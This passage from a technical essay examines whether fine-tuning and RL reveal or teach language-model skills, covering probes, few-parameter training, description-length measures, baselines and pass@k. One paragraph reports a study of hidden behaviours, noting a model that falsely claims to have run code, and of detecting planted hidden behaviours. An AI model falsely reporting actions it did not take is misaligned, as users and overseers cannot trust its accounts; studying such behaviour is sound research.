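Another approach is to check how much the same training could teach if there were no existing skill to reveal. This approach comes from research on probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, the activations may contain that information, or the probe may have learned the distinction from its own training data.

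Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to separate these explanations by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and training the same kind of probe on the random labels. The language model couldn't have learned these labels beforehand, so the probe had to memorise them. They call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

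A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The complex probe's high score on real parts of speech is weak evidence about the language model, because the probe could learn almost any labelling of the words. Using selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse a comparison. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on the language model's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

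An evaluator could adapt this to benchmarks by fine-tuning one copy of a model on the practice questions with correct answers and another copy with the answers shuffled between questions. The second copy can still learn to reply with a single letter, but it can't learn which letter is right. If its score on the real test rises nearly as much as the first copy's, most of the gain came from learning the format. The training should be short, since a long run on shuffled answers may teach the model to ignore the question. For the same reason, a small gain from shuffled answers isn't good evidence that the correct answers taught the skill. The RL experiment that rewarded any readable answer, right or wrong, used a similar principle.

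*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. In real sentences "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels comes only from the probe. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48% on them, even though the paper's other tests suggested that the method learned very little by itself. A pretrained model can apparently make even arbitrary labels easier to learn, so a high control score may exaggerate how much the training could have taught.

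### How few parameters suffice

An evaluator can also limit how many parameters adaptation changes. A hundred parameters stored at 32 bits each take up 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. That is far too little to hold a course in mathematics, so if changing only those parameters greatly improves a model's mathematics, the adaptation must mostly have revealed skill the model already had.

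*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, measured how much of the gain from full fine-tuning remains when only a few randomly chosen parameters can change. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gain. Recovering 95% required training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny fraction of a model with billions. The pattern held across several task types and model families, including reasoning models.

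The number also depends on the training method. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by adjusting only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Its accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with RL, but only to 83% with SFT. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match RL. They argue that SFT makes the model reproduce every detail of a sample solution, including wording irrelevant to the answer, whereas a reward depends only on the answer. An evaluator who used only SFT might therefore conclude that a skill required extensive teaching when a tiny RL update could have brought it out.

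Much of the 15-point gain may also have come from how the test was set up. In a second set of results, whose baselines come from another study, Morris and colleagues list the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised that score by only 3.6 points. On the harder MATH500, however, training 13 parameters (26 bytes) also produced most of the gain from full training. It raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%, compared with 78.2% for full training.

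A small update could bring out a skill or memorised answers. Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models to improve on GSM8K, but Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have been pretrained on similar problems. The parameter count doesn't show whether skill or memorisation raised the score, so the evaluator still needs new questions.

No particular number of parameters separates revealing a skill from teaching it, so comparisons with a control are useful here too. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, looked for behaviours that models show only in rare circumstances. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to do so. A large automated search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

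The researchers fine-tuned the model on obvious examples of each of three behaviours. When they trained only 5% of the trainable parameters, the model reached 64% of the level of false claims that it showed after they trained all of them. For the other two behaviours, the figure was zero. This difference appeared only when they trained an intermediate number of parameters, because the model learned all three behaviours when they trained every parameter and none when they trained too few. In another experiment, on five models built to have different hidden behaviours, the method identified the right behaviour in four.

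These were tendencies rather than skills, since a model that never lashes out at users can presumably still write an angry sentence. But an evaluator could use the same design to test for skills, by running the same limited training on the skill in question and on one that the model clearly lacks. If the first improves with far fewer trained parameters, that is better evidence that the model already had the skill than any fixed threshold would be.

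### Counting the bits a model absorbs

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the amount of training in bits of information instead of examples, because counting examples gives a single letter the same weight as a page of worked mathematics.

They start from the model's loss on an answer, which is $-\log_2 p$ when the model gives the correct answer a probability of $p$. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits, and a probability of about 0.81 gives 0.3 bits. During the first pass through the training data, the evaluator records the loss on each example just before the model trains on it. Excess description length (EDL) is the sum of these losses, minus what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

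$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n L_{\text{test}}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ before training on it, $n$ is the number of examples, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on separate test questions. The result estimates how much information the model learned from the training data that also helps it answer new questions.

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and end at 0.3 after 1,000 examples. The first model's loss stays at 2 for five examples and then drops to 0.3, so its losses add up to $5 \times 2 + 995 \times 0.3 = 308.5$ bits. Subtracting $1{,}000 \times 0.3 = 300$ leaves an EDL of 8.5 bits. The second model improves evenly over all 1,000 examples, so its loss averages about 1.15 bits and adds up to about 1,150. Subtracting the same 300 leaves an EDL of about 850 bits. The second model absorbed about 100 times as much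 information as the first, even though their scores before and after were the same.

A few examples can be enough for the first model because they only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. Suppose it assigns equal probability to eight interpretations of a task, each of which gives a different answer to the first training question. The correct answer rules out seven of them. This supplies only $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, but the model may now do well on every later question.

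Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. When training brings out an existing skill, EDL per example falls because later examples add little. The first model's 8.5 bits come to 0.85 per example over 10 examples and 0.0085 over 1,000. When training teaches a skill with many parts, EDL per example can rise at first, because the model can't handle most new questions until it has seen most of the parts. In one simplified setup, a task consists of $K$ separate concepts and each example shows one at random. EDL per example then peaks at about $1.8K$ examples, or 180 for 100 concepts.

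### How learning the format can mislead

Format complicates this pattern because a model can learn it quickly even when it lacks the skill. Suppose every answer must begin with a set phrase, which adds 10 bits of loss per answer until the model learns it after five examples. Suppose too that the model has to learn the skill gradually, like the second model above. If it sees each example once, the EDL per example is as follows, in bits:

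| Training examples | From format | From the skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.01 | 5.01 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 240 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

An evaluator who stopped at 240 examples would see EDL per example fall steadily and might conclude that the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues call this fall an early transient. Their main text says EDL per example falls first, while their appendix derives an initial rise. Both can be true if the model learns the format within a few examples, as it does here, because the rise would be over before the smallest training set most evaluators would try.

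They recommend measuring the loss only on the answer, or teaching the format separately first, such as by giving worked examples in the prompt. Measuring only the answer is awkward for GSM8K, where the training answer comes at the end of a written solution. A model that has just read the solution can often copy the final number, so its loss on that number is a poor measure of its mathematical ability. The loss on the whole solution would also reflect the writing style. EDL is easier to interpret on benchmarks with short answers.

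### How well the bit count works

The best evidence for EDL comes from experiments that controlled what the models knew. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model multiplication beforehand reduced the information it needed for a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and shifted the pattern from teaching to elicitation. Shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero, as it should when there is nothing general to learn. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that tests the measure on arithmetic, reading, science questions and other tasks, also finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching.

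EDL builds on *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which counted bits for probes, partly to avoid the careful tuning that control tasks require. But EDL still depends on the training settings. If a lower learning rate made the first model's sudden improvement take 50 examples instead of 5, its EDL could rise from 8.5 bits to 85 without any change in what the model had learned beforehand. The evaluator should use the same settings for every model and include a control.

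EDL currently applies only to SFT, so it can't show whether TTRA or another RL method taught a skill. It also doesn't identify what the model learned. The shortcuts in the numerical-reasoning set would probably have given a low EDL too, because a few examples were enough to learn them.

### What the model could already reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the distinction depends on whether the model could already produce the behaviour within a realistic budget of attempts, search and training. They call the set of such behaviours the model's accessible support. Training that makes these behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and training that adds to the set is creation. They argue against drawing the line by type of training, with SFT as imitation of existing behaviour and RL as the discovery of new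 behaviour.

Either training method can reveal a skill or teach one. SFT on a model's own correct attempts only makes those attempts more likely, while SFT on a stronger model's solutions may teach it methods it would never have found. The mathematics data in the 56-model study contained many solutions from stronger models, so knowing which training method was used isn't enough to answer the objection.

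RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, the best possible result of training satisfies

$$\ln\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \ln\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta},$$

where $p$ is the probability of a response before training, $q$ is its probability afterwards, $R$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives a correct solution 1% of the time and a particular wrong one 50% of the time, and only the correct one earns a reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the wrong solution is still about seven times as likely after training. With $\beta = 0.2$, the correct one becomes about three times as likely as the wrong one. The benchmark score could therefore jump although the model could already produce the solution.

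Li and Liu distinguish four situations:

- The model already produces the behaviour reliably, and training stabilises it.
- The behaviour is rare but appears in repeated attempts, and training makes it common.
- The behaviour depends on a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, so the model needs search, tools or feedback along the way to reach it.
- The behaviour is out of reach, and the model needs new information or a different kind of training.

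The first two are elicitation. The last two can involve creation, and researchers disagree about how much of it happens when RL improves reasoning.

An evaluator can check whether the original model already had the skill by sampling many answers to each question. A solution with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. The check works best when lucky guesses are rare. On a four-option test, a model guessing at random will almost certainly pick the right letter at least once in 100 attempts, so the evaluator would have to check its reasoning too.

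Li and Liu offer a conceptual argument without experiments. They also don't give a single way to measure accessible support, so the evaluator has to choose the budget.

### Where the distinction is a matter of degree

That choice can change the answer. Someone who makes five attempts probably won't find the solution with a 1% chance, but someone who can make 500 and check them automatically very likely will. The same training would therefore count as creation with a budget of five attempts and as elicitation with a budget of 500.

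The parameter results don't show a sharp boundary either. In the NeurIPS paper, the share of the gain recovered follows a smooth S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grows. Prior knowledge can also be partial. A model might read a word problem correctly and do the arithmetic, but be bad at deciding which operation comes first. Training on GSM8K problems would then teach it one part of the task and let it use the other two, so it would be wrong to call the whole gain "revealed" or "taught".

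In such cases, reporting the gain together with the amount of training that produced it is more informative. For GSM8K, an evaluator could give each model's score after 0, 100, 10,000 and 600,000 examples. If a model gained 20 points from the first 100 examples and another 15 from the rest, the first 20 points would probably come mostly from task familiarity, provided the model also gained them on a differently worded test. The other 15 could well include newly learned mathematics. Someone who wants to know what the model could already do should use the score after 100 examples, while someone who plans to fine-tune it on a large dataset should use the score after 600,000.

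## Judging reported gains against an adapted baseline

Researchers who propose a new training method usually test the model before and after training and report the difference as a gain. They often run the first test, the baseline, with less care. Like any difference between two scores, this gain combines a difference in skill with a difference in the elicitation gap.

Training a model on mathematics problems usually also makes it more familiar with mathematics tests, so the reported gain is larger than the improvement in skill. A badly run baseline inflates the reported gain further. To remove this excess, an evaluator can compare the new model with an adapted baseline, which is the original model after preparation for the test.

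### One model, many baselines

In 2025, much of the research on RL for reasoning started from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured progress on MATH500. Published scores for this model before any new training differ by more than 20 percentage points. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports about 49%, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports 64.3%, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 72.2%.

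The chat template can account for a difference of more than 20 points. Wu and colleagues got 72.2% from a base model without the template and 50.6% with it, because the model had never trained on conversations and the template's markers were unfamiliar. The instruction-tuned version scored 82% to 84% either way.

Base models also aren't specifically trained to answer correctly. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes a base model that continued a question with a wrong answer and then explained why that answer was wrong, as a textbook might. A scoring program that reads only the first letter would count this as a failure of reasoning.

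Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the baselines in seven widely shared RL papers with Qwen's own reports and Hochlehnert and colleagues' results. Most of the baselines were far too low, and several trained models scored below the original model when it was tested properly. One of the seven papers is the one-example study described earlier, in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the same model before this training, which would reduce the gain from about 38 points to 22.

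On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* objected that the authors hadn't rerun the trained models. If a better test adds 15 points to every model's score, the gain from training stays the same. The authors agreed that rerunning everything would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the trained weights weren't available. Their comparison therefore leaves the published gains unproven but doesn't show that they are false. They also asked whether RL is really improving reasoning if better test settings can achieve the same score, which is a fair question whatever the size of the remaining gain.

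### Steps toward a fair baseline

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by doing the following, roughly in this order:

1. Rerun the original model alongside the trained one, with the same questions, software and hardware. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that AIME 2024 scores for one model varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters.
2. Look for the best prompt for each model, and try it with and without the chat template. The Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4 points on MATH500, compared with Qwen's default prompt. Adding "Let's solve this using Python" raised it by 15.0.
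3. Tune the sampling settings for each model. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, moved some scores by up to 15 points.
4. Allow enough tokens for every model to finish its working.
5. Repair the answer extraction, so that the program accepts equivalent answers such as 1/2 and 0.5.
6. Repeat the test at least ten times if the benchmark is small. AIME has 30 questions a year, so a single question is worth 3.3 points.
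7. Adapt both models in the same way, then report their scores from before and after.

Hochlehnert and colleagues did nearly all of this, but not the last step. The reported gains for Open-RS, a family of models trained with RL, were 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. Under the standard test, its gains over the model it started from weren't statistically significant. That starting model was a small version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning other models on the written reasoning of its much larger R1. Most other RL runs from this model also achieved little, though DeepScaleR made solid gains.

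RL on base models worked better. For example, the RL-trained model Oat-Zero-7B scored 79.4% on MATH500, 15 points above Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But Qwen's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. A developer's instruction-tuned model is a useful extra baseline because it needs no further training, and a new method that can't beat it has little practical appeal. Open Reasoner Zero was the only RL-trained 7B model that clearly beat its instruction-tuned counterpart on most benchmarks.

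The gains also depended on the age of the questions. LIMR, another model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 10 points higher than that model on AIME 2024 but 1 point lower on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such differences to overfitting. Memorisation could also contribute, because Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself could complete some AIME 2024 problems from memory but none from AIME 2025.

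### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding its answers at random, and its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the model any. They often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

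A better baseline removes much of this gain. Random rewards raised the model's score from about 49% to about 70%, and correct rewards raised it to about 78%. Measured from Hochlehnert and colleagues' 64.3%, the gains would be about 6 and 14 points. Measured from Wu and colleagues' 72.2%, random rewards would show no gain and correct rewards would show a gain of about 6 points. These figures are rough because they combine different test set-ups. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary by the chip company's research team, likewise concludes that a correct baseline wouldn't account for all of the claimed gain.

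Random rewards can have an effect because of clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change the model. A typical limit keeps each token's probability between 80% and 120% of its previous value. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit can ever apply, and the net effect is to push the token's probability up even if the rewards are random. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random updates mostly stay between them, so there is almost no net push. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw a similar effect in a toy problem with two equally good choices, where GRPO moved the model toward the choice it was originally more likely to make.

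Random rewards therefore reinforce whatever a model already tends to do. Researchers disagree about what Qwen already tended to do. Shao and colleagues emphasise useful habits, such as working through a problem in code. Wu and colleagues think the model mostly recalled memorised answers. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without seeing the rest. Llama-3.1-8B's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems from May 2025, Qwen completed none.

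Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards had no reliable effect, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. This fits their explanation, but long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways. The model may have fewer useful habits in arithmetic for random rewards to reinforce. Training and testing on new competition problems would have been a closer comparison.

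Later papers haven't settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers in Qwen models, where training appears to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which assumes part of the conclusion. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead emphasises how clipping makes a model's outputs less varied. It also argues that its training data didn't overlap with Qwen's, but that doesn't rule out memorised test questions. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connects such surprising results to how well a model already suits the task.

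An evaluator can use random rewards as a control without resolving this. If correct rewards add 29.1 points and random ones add 21.4, only the remaining 7.7 points can be due to the information in the rewards. The evaluator should repeat the comparison on new questions and with a second model family, since Qwen's results often didn't carry over to other families.

### Reasoning models against adapted base models

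Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with models that other researchers had fine-tuned from it for reasoning. In published scores, the fine-tuned models led by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel adapted the models with TTRA, their method of training on one labelled example and then on majority votes. After that, most of the lead disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. The results were similar for 1.5-billion-parameter models and across four mathematics benchmarks. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which stayed ahead.

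Wang and Heckel also tested a version of Llama-3.2-3B and Oat-Zero-3B, which is the same model after RL. These are the scores in percent:

| | MATH500, published | MATH500, after TTRA | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after TTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.6 | 40.52 | 0.1 | 9.59 |
| After RL (Oat-Zero-3B) | 50.0 | 46.27 | 14.7 | 12.53 |
| Difference | 49.4 | 5.75 | 14.6 | 2.94 |

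A score of 0.6% means 3 right answers out of 500. The model reached 40.52% after TTRA, so the original test barely measured its mathematical ability. The published gain of 49.4 points is therefore a very poor estimate of what the model learned from RL.

TTRA may not account for all of the fall to 5.75 points, though. The difference shrank by 43.65 points, of which 39.92 came from the original model's rise and 3.73 from Oat-Zero's drop from 50.0 to 46.27. Preparation should not normally make a model worse, so the drop suggests that the two columns measure different things. The published scores come from the Oat-Zero paper. Oat-Zero's developers tested its 1.5B and 7B versions with a single answer per question and no randomness, while Wang and Heckel averaged 32 random samples. If Oat-Zero-3B had kept its 50.0, the difference after TTRA would have been 9.5 points. The Qwen models' 27-point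 lead has the same weakness, because their "before" scores also come from other papers. Measuring how much TTRA itself closed the gap would require running every model before and after in the same set-up.

A deeper problem with concluding that the fine-tuning added only familiarity is that the adapted baseline has received much of the training it is meant to help evaluate. Many of the fine-tuned models were trained with RL on mathematics problems, and TTRA is also RL on mathematics problems. In TTRA's second stage alone, the model trains on 38,400 of its own answers.

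Suppose a training method adds $f$ points through familiarity and $r$ through better reasoning. Suppose also that TTRA gives the original model the same $f$, plus $r'$ from better reasoning, and adds nothing to the trained model. The trained model then leads by $f + r$ points before TTRA and $r - r'$ afterward. If $f$ is 20, $r$ is 7 and $r'$ is 6, the gap falls from 27 points to 1, even though about a quarter of the original gain came from better reasoning. A closed gap shows that $r$ and $r'$ are about equal, but both could be zero or both could be large.

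Wang and Heckel's check on left-out questions makes it unlikely that TTRA works by fitting the particular test questions, but a model that had learned to reason better would also pass it. A weaker form of adaptation would be more informative, such as adding worked examples to the prompt or rewarding any readable answer, right or wrong. If that closes the gap with the new training method, the method probably added little besides familiarity. If only TTRA closes the gap, the safer conclusion is that a short RL run with almost no labels can match the new method. That is still a damaging result for an expensive method, and it may be all someone needs to know to decide whether to adopt it.

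The token limit also affects the comparison. Wang and Heckel allowed 3,072 tokens per answer on MATH500 and AIME, and 2,500 on OlympiadBench. Those limits are reasonable for the Qwen2.5-Math models, which Hochlehnert and colleagues tested with 4,096, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill's answers are often much longer. With 32,768 tokens, its 7B version scored 94.1% on MATH500 and 52.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 64.3% and 20.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It kept its lead after TTRA despite the short limit, so its real advantage is probably larger than Wang and Heckel's results suggest. Training on a stronger model's reasoning seems to have improved it in ways that brief adaptation couldn't.

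### What the original model can do in many attempts

Another way to judge a trained model is to give the original one many attempts at each problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Testers estimate it by sampling $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, and counting the number $c$ that are right:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

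The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ answers that contain only wrong answers. If 2 of 10 answers are right and $k$ is 5, there are 252 possible groups, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers. Pass@5 is therefore $1 - 56/252$, or about 78%, while pass@1 is 20%.

RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@100. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and RL raises the chance to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one, so average pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

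Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and also tested it on 821 others:

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
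|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model became much more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but the number it could solve in 256 attempts fell slightly. On MATH500, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 from 34.5% to 74.4%, while pass@256 rose only from 96.2% to 97.2%. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL of this kind makes a model find its existing solutions more often without giving it new ones. By contrast, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B beat its base model at every number of attempts, which is consistent with the lead it kept after TTRA.

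The low first-attempt scores before RL partly reflect unfamiliarity with the test. Yue and colleagues deliberately left worked examples out of the prompt, and Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% on MATH500 for the same base model that scored 34.5% here. Unfamiliarity affects pass@256 less because, in 256 attempts, a model will usually produce some answers the program can read.

With so many attempts, a model may reach some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. They found similar patterns in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is very hard. Memorised answers are harder to rule out. The base model solved 23 AIME 2024 problems, including all 19 that their RL-trained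 model solved, but Qwen models had probably seen some of these problems before.

Hochlehnert and colleagues report no consistent loss of variety after RL, but they tested at most 10 attempts and mostly studied models that had already learned from R1. Yue and colleagues typically saw the base model overtake the RL-trained model at tens or hundreds of attempts, so the two findings are compatible.

The number of attempts allowed matters in any test of what a model can already reach. Yue and colleagues consider up to 1,024 attempts realistic, but a student who wants help with one problem can't pick the right answer out of 1,024. For that student, a rise from 34.5% to 74.4% on the first attempt would be a real improvement, even if RL added no new solutions.

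### Evidence that RL can go further

RL may be able to add more than it did in these experiments. Each of the 450 steps used 128 problems, so the model went through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. We can't tell from this what a long run on a much larger variety of problems would do, and the RL behind current commercial models is far more extensive. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer could eventually overtake the base model. They also suggest that better exploration, or practice in environments where a model can act and get feedback, might produce new abilities. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 slightly improved pass@k, but the base model still scored higher when given enough attempts.

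In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards did better than the best of 16 answers from the untrained model. They think it learned to combine single steps it could already do into longer calculations. Most people would consider that a useful new ability, although the best of 16 attempts is much easier to beat than the best of 256. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct didn't beat the 16-attempt baseline.

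*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can take a model beyond its base when training follows a curriculum, a planned progression of problems. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, Deng (2026) trained Mathstral-7B on prompts that each paired a problem with a smaller model's wrong solution to a different problem. The trained model beat the original on AIME 2025 and 2026 at every number of attempts from 1 to 1,024. At 1,024 attempts, it led by 14.2 points on the 2025 problems and 9.0 on the 2026 problems. Both problem sets are newer than the models, so memorisation is unlikely.

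With the prompt that Deng used for the trained model, the original model scored 64.2% on AIME 2025 instead of 58.4%, which cuts the trained model's lead from 14.2 points to 8.4. On AIME 2026 that prompt lowered the original model's score, so the lead remains 9.0 points. AIME has 30 problems a year, so leads of 8.4 and 9.0 points each amount to about 3 problems. Ordinary GRPO without the wrong solutions came within 3 points of the original model with its better prompt in both years, which is about what Yue and colleagues would predict.

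Deng also counts 13 problems that the original model never solved and the trained one sometimes did, compared with 2 the other way round. On one of the 13, the score at 1,024 attempts rose from 0% to 84.4%, but a few right answers are enough to produce that rise. Deng sampled 2,048 answers per problem in each of two runs, and 2 right answers in one run and 4 in the other would give 84.4%. The original model could plausibly have had a small chance of solving that problem and been unlucky. Luck is a less likely explanation for the overall count of 13 to 2, so the method probably did enable the model to solve some new problems, though it may still solve many of them only rarely.

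## Other errors that adaptation introduces, and how to check for them

An adapted score can be wrong even if the training taught the model nothing new and didn't make it give the same answer every time. For example, the score may depend on which practice data the evaluator chose, or the training settings may suit one model better than another. Some of these errors raise scores and others lower them, so an evaluator can't correct for them all in the same way.

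### The choice of practice data

In the fine-tuning experiment by Wang and Heckel described earlier, switching between four datasets changed one small model's MATH500 score by more than 16 points. Scores on AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench also varied considerably. TTRA was much steadier. Its MATH500 score changed by less than 1 point when Wang and Heckel repeated it with three different labelled examples.

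This comparison somewhat favours TTRA, because the four datasets came from different places while the three labelled examples all came from MATH500 itself. A closer comparison would have drawn several random sets of 1,000 examples from one dataset, or taken TTRA's labelled example from other benchmarks. Three examples are also too few to rule out that another would work badly. In the one-example RL study described earlier, a problem with a wrong label and another that was too hard helped much less than the rest, although TTRA's second stage might compensate for a poor example.

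Training on a poorly matched dataset will usually leave the score too low, but the evaluator can't tell in advance which dataset is poorly matched. The best check is to train on several datasets and report the score from each. When ranking models, the gap between them on each dataset matters more than how much each model's score varies across datasets. Suppose model A scores 60%, 68% and 74% after training on three datasets, and model B scores 57%, 64% and 71%. Both vary by 14 points, but A leads by 3 or 4 points every time, so the choice of dataset hardly affects the comparison. If B had scored 72% with the second dataset, the evaluator couldn't name a winner without explaining why one dataset is more suitable than the others.

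### Test questions without their answers

TTRA also trains on the test questions, though not on their answers. If a model adjusts to those particular questions, it will score higher on them than on new ones. To check this, Wang and Heckel split MATH500 at random into two sets of 250 questions, ran TTRA on one set, and tested about a dozen small models on both. Accuracy was almost the same on both sets, with only a very slight tendency for models to do worse on the questions left out of training.

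This is reassuring, but the models had less chance to overfit in this check than in the method it was meant to test. Because the training set was smaller, Wang and Heckel lowered the second stage's learning rate to a fifth of the one they used in their main experiments on reasoning models. One set of questions may also have been slightly easier than the other. An evaluator can remove that problem by training a second copy of the model on the set the first copy wasn't trained on, then comparing the two copies on each question.

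In *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, Dubey (2024) used a similar paired design on 25 text-classification tasks. Dubey first trained one copy of a model to predict the text of the test items, without their labels, and another copy to predict the same amount of separate text from the same task. Dubey then trained both copies on the same 50 or 100 labelled examples and tested both on the same items.

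With the older models BERT and GPT-2, practice on separate text raised accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points on average, depending on the set-up. Using the test text instead changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.5 points. Averaged over set-ups, the difference was under 1 point on every task and was negative about as often as positive. Dubey then deliberately overtrained GPT-2 on the text, which lowered accuracy by about as much with the test text as with the separate text. Scores also showed no sign of inflation in a further experiment with Mistral 7B, which used no labelled examples.

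Dubey's result supports continued pretraining on unlabelled test text better than it supports TTRA. Dubey's models learned only to predict the text, whereas TTRA rewards a particular answer to each test question, which gives a model more opportunity to settle on answers, right or wrong. An evaluator who uses TTRA should therefore still leave some questions out of the training.

### Unequal tuning effort

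Giving every model the same settings can be unfair. In the 56-model study, fine-tuning made several already heavily trained models, including Llama 3 8B, worse until the researchers lowered the learning rate.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) suggests that this happens because longer pretraining makes a model's weights more sensitive to any change, including fine-tuning. After instruction tuning, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each version, so a badly chosen shared rate can't explain the gap.

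Newer models are usually pretrained on more tokens, so fine-tuning all models at the same high learning rate will tend to hurt newer ones more. This shrinks the newer models' lead, which can look as if the lead had come from task familiarity. An evaluator who sees a lead disappear should check that the leading model's score didn't fall.

Trying several learning rates on every model, as described earlier, avoids most of this problem, but using the same range for all of them can still favour the models it suits best. If a model does best at the lowest rate tried, a lower one might have worked better, so the evaluator should extend the range for every model. If a model stays below its original score at every rate, the adaptation has failed, and the adapted score shouldn't count against the model.

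### Scores near the ceiling

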